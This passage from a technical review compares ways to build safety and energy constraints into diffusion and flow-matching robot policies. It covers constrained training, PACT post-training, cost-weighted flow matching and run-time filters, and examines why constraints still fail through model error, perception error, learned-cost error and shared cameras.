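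| Vehicle | Task reward only | Fixed bonus for small commands | Power limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six thrusters | 2,162 W, 60% | 2,074 W, 60% | 1,651 W, 69% |
| Eight thrusters | 1,884 W, 99% | 2,067 W, 99% | 1,479 W, 99% |
| Tilting propellers | 2,169 W, 91% | 2,115 W, 78% | 929 W, 88% |

The policy with the power limit drew the least power in all twelve combinations of vehicle and task, using 14% to 65% less than the policy trained on the task alone. The fixed bonus increased power in six of the twelve combinations. Wang and colleagues point out that the bonus depends on the size of the commands, while power grows faster than thrust and is higher in reverse, so smaller commands do not necessarily reduce power.

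That explanation also weakens the comparison, because the second and third policies differ both in how the weight is set and in what they penalise. The study did not include a policy with a fixed penalty on power itself, which would have separated the two effects. The paper also does not give the limit in watts, so readers cannot check whether the policies met it. The success rates are hard to interpret because a rate such as 71% cannot come from the reported ten evaluation episodes per setting.

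In one setting, where the vehicle with tilting propellers had to hold its position, the limit cut its power from 1,908 to 751 watts, but its success rate fell from 71% to 56%. Holding a position precisely takes strong corrections, and the limit left too little power for them.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do state their constraint limits in *ECO*, and they tested the trained policy on a real robot. They trained BRUCE, a humanoid 70 centimetres tall, to walk at 0.1 metres per second using at most 60 joules per 24-second episode, an average of 2.5 watts. They calculated mechanical energy with the formula given earlier. A second constraint kept the gait symmetric.

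They also tried nine weights for a fixed energy penalty, and none worked well. Small weights did not save enough energy, and large ones made the robot fall. With constrained training, energy use settled close to 60 joules, even when they varied the multiplier's step size a hundredfold.

Someone still has to choose the limit. The ordinary policy used about 100 joules, so Huang and colleagues tried limits of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 joules and found that 60 gave the best balance between energy use and steady walking. Constrained training therefore replaces a search over weights with a search over limits, which is easier because the limits are in joules and the engineer knows roughly where to start.

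On the real robot, at about 0.12 metres per second, the motors drew 1.7 watts on average with ECO, 3.9 with ordinary reinforcement learning and 9.1 with a planner based on a model of the robot. The power varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.8 watts for ECO, and each of the ten runs lasted only ten seconds, but ECO's reduction of more than half from ordinary reinforcement learning is unlikely to be noise.

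The power limit did not always hold outside the simulator where the robot had learned. In a different simulator, the robot drew 2.97 watts against a limit of 2.92 at a medium speed, and 3.51 against 3.33 at the highest speed. These violations are small, but the policy had no way to detect them, unlike a controller that checks each chunk against a running total, as described in the previous section.

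When Huang and colleagues added limits on self-collision, foot clearance and foot speed at contact, episodes became much shorter and none of the algorithms they tried met all five constraints. Others have trained four-legged robots with many constraints at once, but Huang and colleagues suspect that a humanoid has much less room for safe movement.

### Teaching a diffusion policy to imitate its own guidance

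The underwater and humanoid policies are ordinary networks that output a command directly. Reinforcement learning usually needs to know how probable an action was under the policy. For a diffusion policy, this probability is expensive to compute and only approximate. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, avoid the problem by training a diffusion policy on the gradients of a safety cost. Each round of their method goes as follows:

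1. Run the current policy on the task, and record its observations and action chunks.
2. Add noise to the recorded chunks, and compute the clean-action estimate â₀ with a copy of the policy from the start of the round.
3. Compute the gradient of the safety cost L at â₀, and use it to change the copy's noise prediction ε_old.
4. Train the policy to output the changed prediction.

In the notation used above, the training target is

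ε⁺ = ε_old + Δη · λ · √(1 − ᾱₖ) · ∇L(â₀)

Apart from the factor Δη, this is the guided noise prediction from the sampling loop. The network learns to produce it directly, so the robot no longer has to compute a gradient. Computing the cost function requires the exact positions of objects, but only during training. Afterwards, the policy works from its usual camera images and takes the same time per decision as before.

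The factor Δη divides the change into small steps. With N equal rounds, Δη is 1/N, and each round reweights the previous policy by exp(−λL/N). These weights multiply, so after N rounds the target is the policy's original distribution times exp(−λL), the same tilted distribution that gradient guidance aims at.

PACT needs small steps because it uses neither demonstrations nor a task reward, so if the policy loses the ability to do the task, no training signal restores it. When Wu and colleagues applied the whole tilt at once, success eventually fell almost to zero on both tasks they plotted. They prove that in theory each round changes the policy by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most Δη times the range of the weighted cost. With 20 rounds and a range of 10, the bound is 0.5 per round.

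Wu and colleagues also state a theorem that the average cost never rises from one round to the next. The proof assumes that the robot keeps visiting the same states after the update, but a changed policy may visit different ones. They advise treating the method as a way to reduce risk, not as a formal guarantee.

PACT starts from a constrained problem but keeps λ fixed, so the engineer has to find its value by trial, as with any fixed penalty. The policy collapsed on most tasks when λ was five or ten times the standard value, and safety hardly improved when it was a tenth of that value.

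Like most cost guidance, PACT takes a shortcut by computing the gradient at the clean-action estimate. It limits the resulting error by changing the predictions only in the last 3% of the noise schedule, where the estimate is accurate. By then the sample's route is set, so the method is probably better at small corrections than at detours. Its tests call for small corrections, and none involves going around an obstacle. The three costs penalise a gripper that approaches an object off its axis, two objects that are out of line (such as a bottle and a cup) and a gripper turned the wrong way.

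### PACT against methods that act at run time

Wu and colleagues applied PACT to four diffusion and flow-matching policies on seven simulated tasks for two arms. A run counted as safe if the gripper never poked an object, nothing fell more than five centimetres and nothing tipped over. For π0.5, the average safe rate rose from 37% to 62% and task success from 56% to 81%. The weakest policy gained less, with safety rising from 32% to 41% and success from 27% to 43%, probably because many of its failures came from missing skills. Averaged over the four policies, the gains were 21 percentage points in safety and 23 in success. (The paper's abstract gives 31.0% and 30.7%, which do not match these results.)

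In PACT, safety and success rose together because satisfying the constraints helped with the task. A gripper that knocks over a bottle breaks the safety rule and fails to pick the bottle up. PACT therefore provides little evidence about constraints that compete with the task, such as a tight energy budget.

Wu and colleagues also compared PACT with JM2D, which corrects actions at run time, on four of the tasks using the same base policy. The table lists task success first and the safe rate second. The third row shows a policy trained to imitate the base policy's runs under gradient guidance.

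| Method | Pick two bottles | Hand over apple | Pour water | Stack blocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base policy | 67%, 36% | 63%, 64% | 38%, 20% | 63%, 24% |
| JM2D, at run time | 87%, 66% | 65%, 68% | 75%, 40% | 76%, 27% |
| Imitation of guided runs | 82%, 74% | 74%, 79% | 70%, 41% | 66%, 59% |
| PACT | 96%, 89% | 81%, 82% | 86%, 64% | 80%, 48% |

PACT beat JM2D on every task, with an average safe rate of 71% against 50%. But JM2D is only one run-time method, and Wu and colleagues do not report how safe the base policy was when the same cost gradients guided it directly, which is the more obvious comparison. The imitating policy (third row) was safe in 63% of runs on average, and on the stacking task it was safer than PACT. An imitating policy is seldom much better than the policy it copies, so plain guidance with exact object positions may have come close to PACT.

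Even after training, many runs were unsafe. For block stacking, the share of runs that were both safe and successful can only be narrowed to between 28% and 48%, because the paper does not show how often safety and success coincided.

PACT also worked on a real two-armed robot that moved eggs, pressed in nails, poured from a capped bottle and mounted a heat sink on a graphics card. Over 25 trials per task, the average safe rate and the average share of the task completed each rose by about 36 percentage points. This took eight rounds of 40 practice runs for each task. The first of those 320 runs were about as unsafe as the original policy. That is acceptable with eggs, but with a person in reach, the engineer would have to train in simulation or add a filter for the practice runs.

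In simulation, PACT still worked well when the object positions used in training were off by about two centimetres, so it did not need perfect cameras.

### Weighting the training data by cost

An engineer who has the training data can get the tilted distribution without any cost gradient. Zhang, Zhang and Gu (2025), in *Energy-Weighted Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, change only the weight of each example in the ordinary flow-matching loss. For the straight-line flow used above, the loss is

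E[w(a) · ‖v_θ(xₜ, o, t) − (a − ε)‖²], with w(a) = exp(−λL(a)) / E[exp(−λL)]

Here a is a recorded action, ε is noise and xₜ = t·a + (1 − t)·ε. The term a − ε is the direction from the noise to the action. (The "energy" in the title is the cost L, not physical energy.)

Without the weights, the network learns the average direction from xₜ towards the finished actions that could have produced it. The weights make low-cost actions count for more in that average. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a large enough network, the weighted network learns exactly the velocity that generates the tilted distribution.

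Training the constraint into the policy also avoids the averaging error of cost guidance, because the cost L is applied only to finished actions. Suppose half of the recorded reaches pass the glass on the left and half hit it on the right, and L is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. At λ = 5, about 148 colliding reaches carry as much weight in training as one clean reach. The network therefore learns to go left from the first step of sampling, whereas the usual shortcut in cost guidance starts to steer the sample only when it is already likely to collide.

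The method can only reweight actions in the data. If 50 of 1,000 recorded reaches clear the glass, a large λ leaves the network with about 50 useful examples, and if none do, weighting cannot create one. Zhang and colleagues partly address this shortage by drawing extra actions from the policy, weighting them and training again. As in PACT, the tilt accumulates, so three rounds at λ amount to one round at 3λ.

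They tested the method on reward, with a critic's score in place of the negative cost, and included no safety constraint. On nine simulated locomotion datasets, where a score of 100 matches an expert, weighted training averaged 86.3 with a flow and 86.2 with a diffusion model, compared with 86.6 for the learned run-time guidance of Lu and colleagues. On six maze datasets, it averaged 72.0 with the flow and 77.3 with the diffusion model, compared with 78.3 for guidance. Weighted training was no better at the task, but it was faster. Generating an action took 75 milliseconds with guidance, 56 with the weighted diffusion model and 27 with the weighted flow. The diffusion model gives the fairer speed comparison, because part of the flow's advantage comes from using a flow rather than from weighted training.

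### Training a policy to accept different limits

A policy can also learn a range of limits. SDGD, the planner from the previous section, does this by taking the limit as an input. If such a planner was trained on examples of a drawer being opened with 60, 100 and 150 joules, the engineer can later set the limit to 80 joules without retraining.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues, who built SDGD, found that reward and cost gradients conflict when guidance applies both, as it does in TREBI. The reason is easy to see for a small guided step in the direction ∇R − n∇C, where R is the predicted reward, C the predicted cost and n the weight on cost. To first order, the step changes the cost in proportion to

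∇C · ∇R − n‖∇C‖²

If higher reward tends to come with higher cost, ∇C · ∇R is positive, and the cost falls only if the cost weight n exceeds ∇C · ∇R / ‖∇C‖². That threshold changes from sample to sample. Suppose the only choice is how fast to pull the drawer, and the reward rises by 10 per unit of speed. If the cost rises by 2 per unit, any n above 5 slows the robot down. If the cost rises by only 0.5, n has to exceed 20. A weight large enough for the second case is about four times as large as necessary in the first.

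SDGD avoids this because it uses a gradient only for the reward. That gradient can still push a plan towards higher cost, but it acts on plans that already suit the cost limit. But one cannot expect the planner to meet a limit far below anything in its training data.

### Choosing between training and run-time enforcement

The choice to train a constraint into the policy depends more on how often the constraint changes than on how much computing time training saves. Post-training with 320 real runs per task makes sense for a rule that will hold for years, such as how to grip an egg, but not for each new arrangement of a table. Training makes more sense when run-time enforcement is slow, as with the barrier method that made each denoising step about 15 times slower, or when enforcement would need extra sensors on every robot in a fleet.

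The two approaches also work together. Diffusion-MPC, for instance, relied on fine-tuning to walk reliably before guidance reduced its energy use. Training can make violations rarer, and a filter or safety check can then handle the rest with less need for large edits.

Direct comparisons are scarce, and none of these studies compares constrained training with run-time enforcement of the same energy budget on the same diffusion policy. The last row of the table marks this and the other gaps.

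| | Run-time enforcement | Constrained training | PACT | Weighted training | Limit as an input (SDGD) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New constraint | Change the cost or check | Retrain | Repeat post-training | Retrain | New limit: change the input. New quantity: retrain |
| Data needed | None for a written cost; runs or labels for a learned one | Many simulated runs with reward and cost | The policy's own runs, with object positions | Actions with known costs | Trajectories labelled with total cost |
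| Time per decision | From 0.4 ms extra for a simple filter to double or more | Nothing extra | Nothing extra | Nothing extra; 26% less than guidance for a diffusion model | About 480 ms, including the reward gradient |
| Effect on task success | Up or down, depending on the method and obstacle | Mostly small; down 15 points in one underwater setting | Up 23 points on average | Reward similar to guidance | No comparison with an unconstrained version of the same policy |
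| Assurance | Every run for filters and checks, if their assumptions hold; none for plain guidance | Average over training runs | None for the running robot | Tilted distribution, in the ideal case | Average over episodes, measured but not proved |
| Compared with run-time enforcement on the same policy? | – | No | Yes, with JM2D on four tasks | No for safety; similar networks compared on reward | No; compared with other planners |

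## Why can a constraint be broken although the sampler enforced it?

A sampler enforces a constraint on a predicted motion, which can differ from the motion the robot makes. It also relies on an estimate of where the obstacles are, and sometimes on a learned cost function. An error in the prediction, the estimate or the cost function can make the robot hit a wine glass even though the sampled motion cleared it.

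### When the motion departs from the plan

Zhang and colleagues compared projection with two multiplier methods, counting violations in both the plans and the resulting motion. Their planner generates only future states, such as joint angles and speeds. A separate network, the inverse dynamics model, is trained on recorded motions to predict the action that should take the robot from its current state to the next planned one. If projection changes a planned state to one the robot cannot reach in one step, the network still outputs an action, but the robot ends up in a different state.

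The table covers two simulated robots, each with a speed limit on one joint. The figures are total violations, averaged over ten random environments.

| Sampler | Hopping robot, plan | Hopping robot, motion | Swimming robot, plan | Swimming robot, motion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unconstrained | 2.55 | 2.61 | 8.38 | 1.12 |
| SafeDiffuser | 0 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Projection | 0 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.61 |
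| Primal-dual | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

On the swimming robot, projection produced plans that never broke the limit, but the robot's motion still had more than half the violation measured without constraints. The multiplier methods produced plans that slightly exceeded the limit, yet the robot itself hardly ever did. Zhang and colleagues think this is because those plans stayed closer to the recorded motions, where the inverse model is most accurate. On the hopping robot, projection did slightly better than the multiplier methods, so the number of violations in a plan doesn't reliably predict which sampler will be safest when the robot moves.

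All these robots replanned after every action. When the swimming robot executed two actions before replanning, its average reward fell from 57–89, depending on the sampler, to 2–12. Most samplers also had fewer violations, probably because the robot hardly moved. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower reward to errors that build up between plans. A policy that outputs commands directly needs no inverse model, but errors in the predicted motion can still grow over a chunk of eight commands.

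The gap was wider with a moving obstacle. A simulated ball had to avoid another ball, and it broke this constraint 37.7% of the time when the sampler did not enforce it, 25.8% with projection, 2.2% with the primal-dual method and 1.6% with the augmented Lagrangian. These rates appear to be shares of time steps, not of trials. Part of the multiplier methods' advantage came from using the barrier setting that best suited each sampler. This setting, κ, is the share of the remaining distance that the robot may use up in one step. When κ was 0.3 for all three, the rates were 25.8% with projection, 10.4% with the primal-dual method and 9.3% with the augmented Lagrangian. Projection's rate also varied widely between environments, with a reported error of 13.9 percentage points.

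Lowering κ made projection safer but both multiplier methods less safe, even though a smaller κ makes the robot slow its approach earlier. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the more cautious plans were too far from the training data for the inverse model to follow.

Barrier conditions also assume that the system starts in a safe state. When the two balls started in contact, all three samplers broke the constraint 67 to 75% of the time. With an initial gap of a quarter of the balls' combined radii, the rates were 8 to 20%.

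### Planning with a margin for error

The usual remedy is to tighten the constraint, which means planning for a stricter limit than the real one. Römer, von Rohr and Schoellig (2024), in *Diffusion Predictive Control with Constraints*, write the robot's motion as

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ) + wₜ, with ‖wₜ‖ ≤ w_max

where f is a known model and wₜ is its error. After each denoising step, their method projects the plan onto trajectories that both obey f and satisfy the constraint, so the robot should be able to follow them. It also shrinks the set of allowed states to leave room for the error.

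Suppose the gripper must stay 5 centimetres from the glass and can end up 2 millimetres from its predicted position after one command. The sampler should then plan for 5.2 centimetres. If the robot executes several commands before replanning, the error after j commands can reach

w_max · (1 + L + L² + … + Lʲ⁻¹)

where L is the most by which one step can multiply a difference between two states. With L = 1, the margin grows to 1.6 centimetres after eight commands and 5 centimetres after 25, the number that π0 executes on fast robots. With L = 1.1, it grows to 2.3 centimetres after eight commands and almost 20 after 25. A 20-centimetre margin around the glass may leave no way to reach the drawer.

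As Lakshminarayanan, Phadake and colleagues point out in *Test-Time Constraint-Aware Diffusion Predictive Control* (2026), the method's guarantee depends on a valid error bound. If an arm picks up a heavier object than its model assumes, its error may exceed w_max. An engineer can measure the errors instead of assuming a bound. *End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control with Probabilistic Constraint-Satisfaction Guarantees for Building Demand Response* (2026) sets a separate margin for each prediction step from a learned model's multi-step prediction errors. That paper is about controlling buildings, but the idea suits action chunks. An engineer could record how far the arm is from its predicted position after one command, two commands and so on, and use, say, the 95th percentile at each step as that step's margin.

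Lakshminarayanan and colleagues avoid an error bound altogether. Their controller checks a batch of predicted plans and then adjusts the guidance scale:

λ ← λ + η · (share of plans that fail − permitted share)

The rule adjusts λ between zero and a fixed maximum, so λ doesn't need to be tuned by hand. But the rule counts failures in the model's predictions, not in the robot's motion. If the model predicts in every plan that the gripper will be 3 centimetres farther from the glass than it really will be, the plans may all pass the check, and then λ will not rise.

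### Plans that score well but cannot happen

Choosing among plans can make the gap worse. A critic scores each plan by its predicted future, and a plan that passes through a wall may score highly because it is short. *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that a planner chose such plans in a simulated maze when it drew 500 candidates per decision.

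Their method, SAGE, adds a separate estimate of whether the robot can carry out the start of a plan. One network learns a compact description of states from recorded motions, and another learns to predict the next description from the current one and the action. For each candidate, SAGE averages the difference between the predicted and the planned descriptions over the first ten steps. This average, E, is the "energy" in the title and has nothing to do with physical energy. SAGE discards the fifth of the candidates with the highest E and executes the first action of the plan with the highest value of

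critic's score − 0.1 · E

To test the measure, Lu and colleagues shuffled the actions within a short stretch of recorded motion, so that they no longer matched the states. A step from the shuffled stretch had a higher E than an unaltered step 94 to 99% of the time, depending on the type of task. Over 18 simulated tasks, SAGE raised the average score from 95.6 to 97.7 and added 6.8% to the computing time. In the three mazes, the score rose only from 161.6 to 163.1, which could be chance, though the planner was already close to the maximum on two of them.

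SAGE needs no retraining of the planner, but it needs the planner's training data or similar data. It also doesn't account for new obstacles. A reach through the place where the glass now stands has a low E if the demonstrators often moved the arm through there.

### When the safe set is wrong

A robot that follows its plan exactly can still hit a glass if the sampler has the wrong position for it. Some filters locate obstacles only at the start of an episode, because querying a vision-language model about which objects to avoid takes too long to repeat while the robot moves.

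*Your Model Already Knows* avoids this problem by reading the attention weights inside π0.5, which show which parts of the image the policy is using at that moment. Its filter takes the object with the most attention to be the arm's target and treats every other object as an obstacle. A fast detector tracks the objects, and the filter updates their positions 20 times a second. The table gives averages over four sets of simulated tasks.

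| Filter | Collisions, still obstacle | Collisions, moving obstacle | Safe success, moving obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 82% | 76% | 21% |
| Obstacle located once | 21% | 71% | 26% |
| Obstacles tracked at every step | 27% | 27% | 56% |

When the obstacle stayed still, the filter that located it only once did slightly better than the one that tracked it, probably because the simulator gave it the exact position. That position was almost useless after the obstacle had moved for a second and a half. The paper's abstract gives the advantage of tracking as "43%", but this is a difference in percentage points.

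Tracking still left collisions in more than a quarter of episodes. Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, help to separate the causes. Their filter also works on top of π0.5, but it protects the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper. In one test, an object moved 30 centimetres at 5 centimetres per second, and Agarwal and Raghunathan replaced parts of the camera-based estimate with exact data from the simulator:

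| What the filter knew about the object | Collisions |
| --- | --- |
| No filter | 46.0% |
| Position at the start only | 30.3% |
| Shape and motion from cameras | 22.4% |
| Shape from cameras, exact motion | 20.2% |
| Exact shape and motion | 18.4% |

Tracking by camera recovered about two thirds of the protection lost by using an outdated position, although the two versions also gave the object detector different text prompts. Perfect perception would have prevented only another four collisions per 100 episodes. Agarwal and Raghunathan count any unplanned shift of the object by more than a millimetre as a collision, so in some of these collisions the arm did not touch the object. When only episodes with recorded contact are counted, the filter reduced the collision rate from 54% to 13% across six kinds of motion.

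The remaining collisions have several possible causes. The filter does not protect the elbow or upper arm, and it only approximates how the other links will move. When no command satisfies every condition, the filter executes the policy's original command, whereas the one in *Your Model Already Knows* stops the arm. Agarwal and Raghunathan therefore treat the reduction in collisions as a measured result, not a guarantee.

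Their barrier condition also leaves out the object's velocity. The earlier example of a gripper that must stay 5 centimetres from a glass shows why this matters. With b as the distance beyond that margin, the filter lets the gripper approach at up to 2b centimetres per second. If someone also pushes the glass towards the gripper at v centimetres per second, b changes at a rate of

db/dt = −2b − v

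and settles at −v/2. At 5 centimetres per second, the gripper ends up 2.5 centimetres inside its margin. At anything above 10, the glass reaches the gripper, even if the filter always knows exactly where the glass is. Adding the object's velocity to the condition solves this if the estimate of the velocity is accurate and the arm can retreat fast enough.

Small errors in an object's position matter less than protecting the wrong object. When Agarwal and Raghunathan shifted the filter's model of a still object by 2.5 centimetres, the filter kept 92% of its benefit, and at 5 centimetres it kept 73%. In six of 624 episodes, the vision-language model gave a plausible but wrong name, so the filter protected the wrong object. Treating everything except the target as an obstacle avoids this mistake, but it depends on identifying the target correctly.

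Agarwal and Raghunathan also tried the filter on a small real arm, with a person moving the object by hand. With the filter, the arm touched the object in 3 of 16 episodes and completed the task in 11. Without it, the arm touched the object in 11 of 16 and completed the task in 13.

### When the learned cost is wrong

A hand-written cost function, such as one based on the distance to the glass, fails if the distance estimate is wrong. A learned cost function can also fail because the network had little training data on similar actions. Guidance makes this worse because it steers the sampler towards actions whose cost the network underestimates, as also happens with classifier guidance.

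Suppose a network correctly assigns the same cost to 99% of the policy's chunks, but assigns a cost 0.5 lower to the other 1%, which are actually more dangerous. At λ = 10, exact guidance multiplies the odds of sampling a misjudged chunk by e⁵ ≈ 148, so these chunks make up 60% of what the robot executes. The network would have scored 99% accuracy in a test on the unguided policy's chunks. An engineer therefore has to test a learned cost on chunks from the guided sampler, at the guidance scale the robot will use.

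Sun and Cheng (2026), in *Calibrated LRT Guidance for Offline Diffusion Policies*, measured how often guidance leaves the training data. They counted an action as outside the data if it was unusually far from the recorded actions in similar states. On three simulated locomotion datasets, 4 to 13% of actions were outside the data when a critic's gradient guided the policy, compared with 0.4 to 1.8% for their own method. The two methods were closer on two other datasets, and on a sixth their own method did worse, at 10.8% against 5.3%. The critic's gradient earned more reward on all six, so leaving the data is not always harmful, but it does mean relying on the network where its errors are likely to be largest.

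Their method, LRT-Diffusion, limits guidance by calibration, which means setting a threshold on held-out data so that a particular error occurs no more often than a chosen rate α. The policy has two outputs, a "background" prediction trained on all the recorded actions and a "good" prediction trained on the fifth that a critic rated highest. Each denoising step then works as follows:

1. Compare the evidence so far, ℓ, with the threshold τ, and compute β = β_max · sigmoid((ℓ − τ)/δ), where δ sets how abruptly guidance switches on.
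2. Move the mean of the next sample a fraction β of the way from the background prediction to the good one, and draw the sample.
3. Add to ℓ the logarithm of how much more probable that sample is under the good prediction than under the background one.

To set τ, Sun and Cheng run the sampler 3,000 to 5,000 times from held-out states, under the assumption that the background prediction is correct. They choose the τ that ℓ exceeds in a fraction α of these runs. With n runs and a confidence of 1 − ζ, the true rate is then at most

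α + √(log(2/ζ) / (2n))

With 5,000 runs and 95% confidence, the second term adds 1.9 percentage points to the bound. This hardly matters for a target of 20%, but for 0.1%, the strictest target Sun and Cheng tried, the bound guarantees only 2%.

The error rate α covers false activations, cases where the evidence passes the threshold although the background prediction is correct. It does not cover collisions or other broken constraints. Without guidance, there would be no false activations, but the robot would imitate its demonstrators and hit a glass that they never had to avoid. The calibration holds only if the held-out states resemble those the robot will meet and the sampler stays the same. When Sun and Cheng deliberately gave the background prediction the wrong variance, the rate of false activations rose.

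Calibrating for safety requires measuring either violations or an error that leads to them. CAST, for example, uses recorded forecast errors to set its obstacle margins. LRT-Diffusion needs a policy trained with two outputs, so an engineer cannot add it to an ordinary frozen policy.

### Altered images and shared cameras

*Test-time Adversarial Takeover* (2026) showed that an attacker who alters the camera images can redirect a frozen diffusion policy while it runs. Calibration on ordinary data does not protect against this attack, because the attacker chooses inputs that the data did not contain. Whether a safety check still works depends on where it gets its information.

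| Check | Source of information | Shares the policy's camera? | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critic that takes the policy's images | Policy's camera | Yes | Can misjudge the same scene as the policy |
| Filter in *Your Model Already Knows* | Cameras and the policy's own attention | Yes, and part of its network | Can mistake an obstacle for the target |
| Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter on the real arm | External camera that also feeds the policy | Yes | Can lose track of the object |
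| Obstacle filter with motion capture | Separate cameras and markers | No | Misses objects without markers |
| Fixed forbidden zone | Joint sensors and a stored map | No | Misses anything new |
| Limit on joint speed or effort | Joint sensors or the commands themselves | No | Ignores obstacles |

Even without an attacker, a policy and a filter that share a camera can fail together. Suppose the policy misses the glass in 10% of runs and the filter misses it in 5%. If the failures are independent, both miss it in 0.5% of runs. If glare on the shared camera causes the failures, both may miss it in as many as 5%. Adding a second camera does not always make the failures independent, because depth cameras of the same type often have trouble with transparent objects such as a wine glass.

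Checks that use only joint sensors still work when the camera image is wrong, but they cannot detect the glass. A speed limit enforced this way reduces the force of a collision that the other checks fail to prevent.
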